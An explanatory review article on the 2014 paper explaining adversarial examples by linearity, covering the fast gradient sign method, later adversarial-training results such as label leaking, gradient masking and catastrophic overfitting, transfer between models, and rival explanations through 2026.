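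An ensemble of twelve networks remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, although averaging should remove them if they come from the quirks of individual networks. The networks differed in their starting weights, dropout masks and order of training examples. An attack on the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack designed for just one member still produced 87.9%, so the networks evidently shared the weakness it exploited.

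Goodfellow and colleagues used a generative model to test the idea that a classifier would be safer if it also learned what real digits look like, because it could then be unsure about anything that did not resemble one. They chose the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) because it classifies digits without a separate classifier on top and because they could compute its gradients. Its error on unaltered digits was only 0.88%, but FGSM fooled it even more often than it fooled the maxout network. They concede that some other form of generative training might help, although the paper's closing summary omits this qualification.

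The radial basis function (RBF) network was the one alternative that behaved differently. A linear unit responds more and more strongly the further an input lies in one direction. An RBF unit responds only near a central point μ, giving its label the probability

p = exp((x − μ)·β(x − μ))

where the matrix β makes the exponent negative away from μ. Far from every centre, all the probabilities are close to zero. The network was wrong on 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. It was therefore easy to fool but gave a clear warning when it was wrong.

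The RBF network's 1.2% confidence is not directly comparable with a softmax classifier's, because a softmax classifier with ten labels always gives at least one of them 10% or more, while the RBF network's probabilities need not add up to 1. The paper gives no error rate for this network on clean images, so it is unknown how much of the 55.4% error is due to the attack. Shallow RBF networks generalise poorly because their units do not tolerate ordinary variation such as a shifted digit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep ones, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data. They conclude that models that are easy to train are easy to fool, and hope that better optimisation methods could train more nonlinear models. The evidence for this trade-off is thin, because it consists of failed attempts for which the paper gives no figures.

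### What later work found about one-step training

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network only with FGSM, the attack it had trained on. When Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, the FGSM-trained Inception v3 was suspiciously accurate on FGSM pictures, classifying 88.7% of them correctly at ε = 8, compared with 76.6% of clean pictures. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step is so regular that the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking, and it disappeared when they used attacks that did not depend on the correct label.

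They then retested the MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 examples, at ε = 0.3. Leaking can therefore account for less than one percentage point of the drop in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The ImageNet networks had a more serious weakness against multi-step attacks. After training on one-step examples that did not leak labels, Inception v3 correctly classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images at ε = 16, but only 1.5% of those made in many small steps. Its accuracy on clean images also fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%, whereas adversarial training had raised clean accuracy on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training improves clean accuracy only when a network would otherwise overfit, which is more likely on a small dataset. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, acknowledged that the strongest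 later defences tended to reduce clean accuracy.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why one-step training can fail. A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust, or by making its loss surface curve so sharply around each picture that a single gradient points in a poor direction. In the second case, adversarial examples still exist but FGSM no longer finds them, an effect known as gradient masking. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% under a one-step attack and 36.3% on examples made for an undefended network, Inception v4. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps caused 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original picture.

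Tramèr and colleagues point to the 19.6% and 17.9% from 2014 as an earlier hint of the same problem. They also trained four kinds of network on MNIST with FGSM. One had an error rate of 3.7% under FGSM, but 29.3% on examples made for another network. The fully connected network, the closest of the four to the 2014 one, had an error rate of 25.5% under plain FGSM and 47.5% with the random first step. The 17.9% therefore probably overstates the 2014 network's robustness, although the gap in 2014 was much smaller than most of these.

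The remedy that lasted was to train against a stronger attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where no element of δ is larger than ε

Training minimizes the loss that the attack tries to maximize. FGSM solves the attack's inner problem in one linear step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the limit, takes many small FGSM steps and moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back inside it. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried at ε = 0.3, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% at ε = 8 out of 255. Networks trained on FGSM examples showed no robustness to PGD at large ε, but FGSM training worked reasonably well at small ε,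 where the loss is closer to linear. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need to be larger than ordinary ones, which fits the 2014 paper's increase to 1,600 units per layer.

Success on MNIST is weak evidence about harder tasks, because even rounding the pixels works as a defence there, and it does not work for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues rounded each pixel to black or white before giving the image to an ordinary network, and a many-step attack at ε = 0.3 then caused at most 11.4% error.

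PGD makes training several times slower, which gave researchers a reason to return to FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM training could work if each attack started from a random point within the perturbation limit. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their network kept 88.77% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.90% for one trained on PGD. On CIFAR-10, the random start and a slightly larger step gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM training ended at 0.00%. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which the network first becomes fairly robust and then suddenly loses all resistance to PGD.

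Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same moment the network stopped being locally linear, so gradients at nearby points no longer agreed. The random start only postponed the problem, and at ε = 10 out of 255 accuracy again fell to zero. It helped mainly by making the perturbation smaller on average, and plain FGSM with a shorter step did about as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse by adding a penalty that keeps the gradients around each image aligned.

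FGSM works because ordinary networks are nearly linear over short distances, and training against it pushes a network to become less linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had wanted this, but the network remains just as easy to fool with a better attack, so nonlinearity alone is not a defence. In the experiments where they observed the sudden collapse, Wong and colleagues and Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained only on adversarial examples, unlike Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. But Kurakin and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues included clean examples, as in 2014, and their one-step training still failed against stronger attacks.

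Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network losing features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that controls a network's output, which recalls label leaking. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% of the robustness, so the loss provided almost no signal for reversing the collapse.

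Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops. This does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too. It did prevent every collapse when combined with a more elaborate one-step method, which had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. The resulting networks had 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Pan reports these as the best results for fast methods, and the CIFAR-100 figure is 0.25 points above that of a many-step method that takes about twice as much computation to train. One-step training can now compete with many-step training on these benchmarks, but even the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies almost half of the attacked pictures.

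## Transfer between models and the early reception

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy write in their introduction that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". In the abstract they make the much stronger claim that it is "the primary cause" of neural networks' vulnerability. The algebra and the experiment on 3s and 7s show that a linear model can fail in this way, but a deep network might share that weakness and still fail mainly for some other reason. The two arguments for the stronger claim were FGSM's success against networks and the transfer of adversarial examples between models, which was hard to account for with earlier explanations.

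### Why adversarial examples transfer

Separately trained networks often give the same wrong label to an adversarial example. In the linear account, a perturbation works if it is large enough and points even roughly along the gradient of the loss. The direction matters more than the exact point, so an attack on one model should also work on any model with similar weights. If adversarial examples instead sat in tiny pockets created by the quirks of each network, separately trained networks would have different pockets, and even less reason to agree on a wrong label.

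The earlier example of 784 weights of size 0.1 shows how similar two models need to be for an attack to transfer. With ε = 0.25, the attack moves the first model's score by 19.6. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, and three quarters of them have the same sign as the first model's. The attack then pushes the second model's score in the intended direction at 588 pixels and in the opposite direction at 196, for a total shift of 9.8, half the shift in the first model. If only half the signs matched, as expected by chance, the shifts would cancel.

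Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data, simply because machine learning generalises. To test this, they made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and a shallow RBF network:

| Model | Same wrong label as maxout, on all examples that fooled maxout | Same wrong label, where both models erred |
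|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The first column depends partly on how often each model misclassified these examples. Dividing it by the second column gives those error rates, about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the RBF network. The second column is therefore the better test of the hypothesis, and in it softmax regression, the linear model, agreed with maxout far more often than the RBF network did.

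But 54.3% is a high rate of agreement for a model that was supposed to be nonlinear. Guessing among the nine wrong labels would give 11%. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's mistakes 53.6% of the time, from which Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that it too has a strong linear component. The agreement may instead arise because some digits look alike, so that any classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. The paper doesn't report how often the models agree on ordinary mistakes, which would help to distinguish between these explanations. If resemblance between digits explains the RBF network's agreement, linearity accounts for only the remaining 30 points or so. Goodfellow and colleagues admit that their hypothesis does not explain all of maxout's mistakes, or all of those that transfer. They conclude that linear behaviour is "a major cause" of transfer, which is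 a weaker claim than the one in their abstract.

They also followed a single digit, a 4, as they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The network's scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong labels held over long stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) gave stronger support for the importance of direction by showing that one faint pattern, computed from a fairly small set of pictures, could make a network misclassify most natural images. This gave some support to the claim that perturbations carry over from one picture to another, but the researchers had searched for a pattern that would work on many pictures, while the 2014 draft had reused one made for a single digit. The 2016 pattern also worked well on other networks.

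### Fooling images and rubbish classes

The flaws of deep learning were already under discussion when the paper appeared. KDnuggets had published an article called *Does deep learning have deep flaws?* in June 2014 (cited in Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, 2015). In the same month as Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described the reverse problem. Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent, or an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly altered images and kept the best, to produce pictures that no person could recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with near certainty. After a network was retrained to reject these "fooling images", the same methods produced new ones that fooled it.

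Goodfellow and colleagues respond in their appendix on rubbish-class examples. They argue that such inputs are easy to find and that deep networks are not the only models with the problem. A linear model's scores become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data, so almost any distant point should do. They drew each pixel at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a model gave any label a probability above 50%:

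| Model | Noise matched to | Error rate | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate yes-or-no output for each label | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear account predicts the RBF result, since RBF units respond only near their centres. It explains the other results less well, because the deep network did much worse than the purely linear model. Linearity can explain why both fail, but something else must explain the difference, perhaps the way several layers magnify a signal. The noise is also an extreme test for MNIST models, because about half of its pixel values are below zero, the value for black.

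On this evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues call the optimisation methods of Nguyen and colleagues "overkill", though they allow that ImageNet may need them. They also concede that Nguyen and colleagues had set themselves a harder task, producing a fooling image for a chosen label. Plain noise is unsuitable for this, because on CIFAR-10 49.7% of the errors were "frog" and none were "airplane". Adding one FGSM step towards the chosen label succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten labels. The rate was lowest for airplanes, at 24.7%, or about four attempts per success on average. With a thousand labels the method might do worse, since a step towards one label could easily raise the score of another.

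After training on the noise, a maxout network rejected all of it without losing accuracy on digits, but noise with an added FGSM step still fooled it.

### The public argument

Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, wrote *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* for KDnuggets in response to press coverage of the 2013 paper and the fooling images. Lipton thought the coverage was sensational because nearly all machine learning methods have the same flaws. An attacker could change the answer of a logistic regression model with thousands of features by setting one feature to an extreme value. This is a simpler weakness than the one Goodfellow and colleagues describe, in which no single change is large, and Lipton notes that images differ because their pixel values have a limited range. Lipton also doubted the practical threat, since a spammer can see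 which messages a filter blocks but is unlikely to get the filter needed to compute an attack.

The article led to a discussion in the comments with Goodfellow and Bengio. The site's editor asked Goodfellow to expand on it, and Goodfellow wrote a list of eight misconceptions. Goodfellow agreed with Lipton that the problem is not limited to deep learning, and reported fooling every model tested, even nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training example. But Goodfellow disagreed about whether attackers need access to the model. Transfer, earlier used as evidence about the cause of adversarial examples, also made them a security concern, because attackers can train their own model, attack it, and use the results against a system whose internals they have never seen.

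Some claims in the list go further than the evidence. Goodfellow writes that adversarial training "improved the state of the art" on MNIST, but the paper described its result as statistically indistinguishable from the previous best. He also argues that people do not make the same mistakes as the models, because if they did, adversarial examples would transfer to us as optical illusions. That claim was later disputed, as the title of the 2018 paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* shows.

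On 30 March 2015, the computer vision researcher Andrej Karpathy posted *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, which described a larger experiment much like the 2014 paper's one on 3s and 7s. He trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. For such a model, the gradient of a label's score is that label's weights, so adding a faint copy of the "goldfish" weights to any picture makes the model classify it as a goldfish. Karpathy called the 2014 paper required reading and credited it with first identifying linear functions as the flaw.

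An obvious weakness of the demonstration, which Karpathy points out, is that even the best version of the classifier was right only 3.0% of the time, so there was little correct behaviour to disrupt. The demonstration was more useful for showing how regularisation affected the classifier's vulnerability. With strong weight penalties, the altered pictures looked noticeably different from the originals, but accuracy fell to 1.6%. With very weak penalties, accuracy was 2.8%, and invisible changes produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. All of these models were equally linear, so linearity alone could not determine how easy a model was to fool.

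### Objections from other researchers

In November 2015, Luo, Boix and colleagues published the first detailed tests on large networks in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They attacked three ImageNet networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. If a network were linear throughout, a perturbation would change the score for a label by the same amount whether it was added to a photograph or shown alone. Luo and colleagues found no relation between the two effects. Close to the original photograph, however, the score changed roughly linearly, and a local linear fit was orders of magnitude more accurate than the global one.

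The effect also depended on where the perturbation was. When Luo and colleagues kept only the part on the object, it reduced accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation. When they kept only the part on the background, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. They concluded that networks act linearly only for small changes to regions containing an object they recognise. This corrects the linear explanation more than it refutes it, since FGSM needs the network to be linear only near the image under attack. But it does weaken the idea that every network resembles one overall linear classifier. Their transfer result weakens that idea too. With perturbations that were at most slightly visible, a network's accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% under attacks made for it, but stayed at 40% or above under attacks made for the other networks.

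Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tried a different kind of attack. They altered a source picture until its activations in a chosen layer of the network resembled those of an unrelated guide picture. No pixel changed by more than 10 levels out of 255. In a test of 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered picture its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label.

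To test whether linearity could explain this, Sabour and colleagues computed the attack on a linear approximation of the network around the source picture. The resulting pictures stayed at least 80% as far from the guide as the source had been, while the ordinary attack cut the distance to 50% or less in most layers. Linearity therefore does not seem to explain this attack, but it could still account for ordinary adversarial examples, which only have to push one score past another, a much easier task than matching thousands of activations at once. The attack also worked nearly as well on networks with random weights, which suggests that it depends more on the network's design than on what the network learned from data. Sabour and colleagues thank Goodfellow for feedback on the work.

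In August 2016, Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" and argued that it was wrong. Tanay and Griffin agreed that the shift w·η grows with the number of pixels, but pointed out that the score w·x grows too, so the ratio between them need not change. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, even though the large images had about fifty times as many pixels.

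However, enlarging a digit adds pixels but hardly any information, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested photographs in 2026. The typical change per pixel needed to fool a network was about four times smaller at a resolution of 400 than at 64 on one of their datasets, and about 2.4 times smaller on another. The number of pixels can evidently affect how easily a network is fooled, but does not always do so.

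Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker can change the classification only by shifting the right half past mid-grey, which a person would also notice. Tanay and Griffin admit that the example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is always enough to produce adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had put the point more carefully, writing that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples.

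Tanay and Griffin also object that the linear and deep cases look different. The pattern that fools a linear model on 3s and 7s is visible, and they think it plainly resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, although Goodfellow and colleagues had said that people would not recognise it. The pattern that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. They therefore think the linear model's failure does little to explain the deep network's.

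Their own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes along the directions in which pictures vary. It can tilt steeply in the other directions without changing many answers, but it then passes close to every picture. In one of their calculations, the pictures have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the pictures but brings it about six times closer to the pictures overall.

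Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation keeps a linear boundary upright and weak regularisation lets it tilt, which would explain what Karpathy saw. They argue that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples, but they do not show that it is unnecessary, since their mathematics deals with flat boundaries and extending it to deep networks is a conjecture. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to deep networks and suggested that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. That might also explain why the weights of the adversarially trained network of 2014 were easier to interpret.

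### How researchers judge the explanation now

Goodfellow later co-authored *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list among the geometric alternatives to the linear hypothesis. The most influential rival explanation came a year later, when Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that small changes can destroy. In the key experiment, as Gorton and Lewis summarise it, the researchers altered pictures towards a wrong label, gave them that label, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary pictures correctly, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes. This offers another reason for transfer, because networks trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile patterns. It is compatible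 with the 2014 view that networks learn similar weights, but it places the cause in the data.

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which causes some interference between them. Suppose that many features each overlap with a target feature by a small amount a_i. An attacker who activates each one by δ_i changes the target by Σ δ_i a_i, which has the same form as the 2014 paper's sum but is taken over features instead of pixels.

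Gorton and Lewis found that in small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they had only indirect evidence that robust versions of it have less superposition. They say they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability to adversarial examples superposition causes, and that there is still no consensus on the mechanism.

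Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested transfer more directly. They trained small networks on an artificial task that let them control how the features were arranged. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. This is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed, and the main networks in this experiment were linear, so superposition here adds to the linear account without replacing it. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but explicitly do not claim that it is necessary.

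Papers from 2026 treat the linear explanation as important but incomplete. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it "foundational", but objects that it does not easily explain why many-step attacks beat FGSM. The objection is fair if linearity is meant as the full explanation, since extra steps would gain nothing on a linear model. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in a network's accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear the network is. This assumes the 2014 explanation is correct, and the measure could mislead because a network can also resist FGSM through gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls near-linear behaviour "a primary factor" in the vulnerability, whereas the 2014 abstract called it "the primary cause".

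ICLR published both papers but has honoured only the earlier one. ICLR (2024) named *Intriguing properties of neural networks* runner-up for its first Test of Time award, saying that the paper had helped to start research on adversarial attacks and defences. When papers from 2015 became eligible, ICLR (2025) gave the award to the paper on the Adam optimiser and named a machine translation paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio runner-up.
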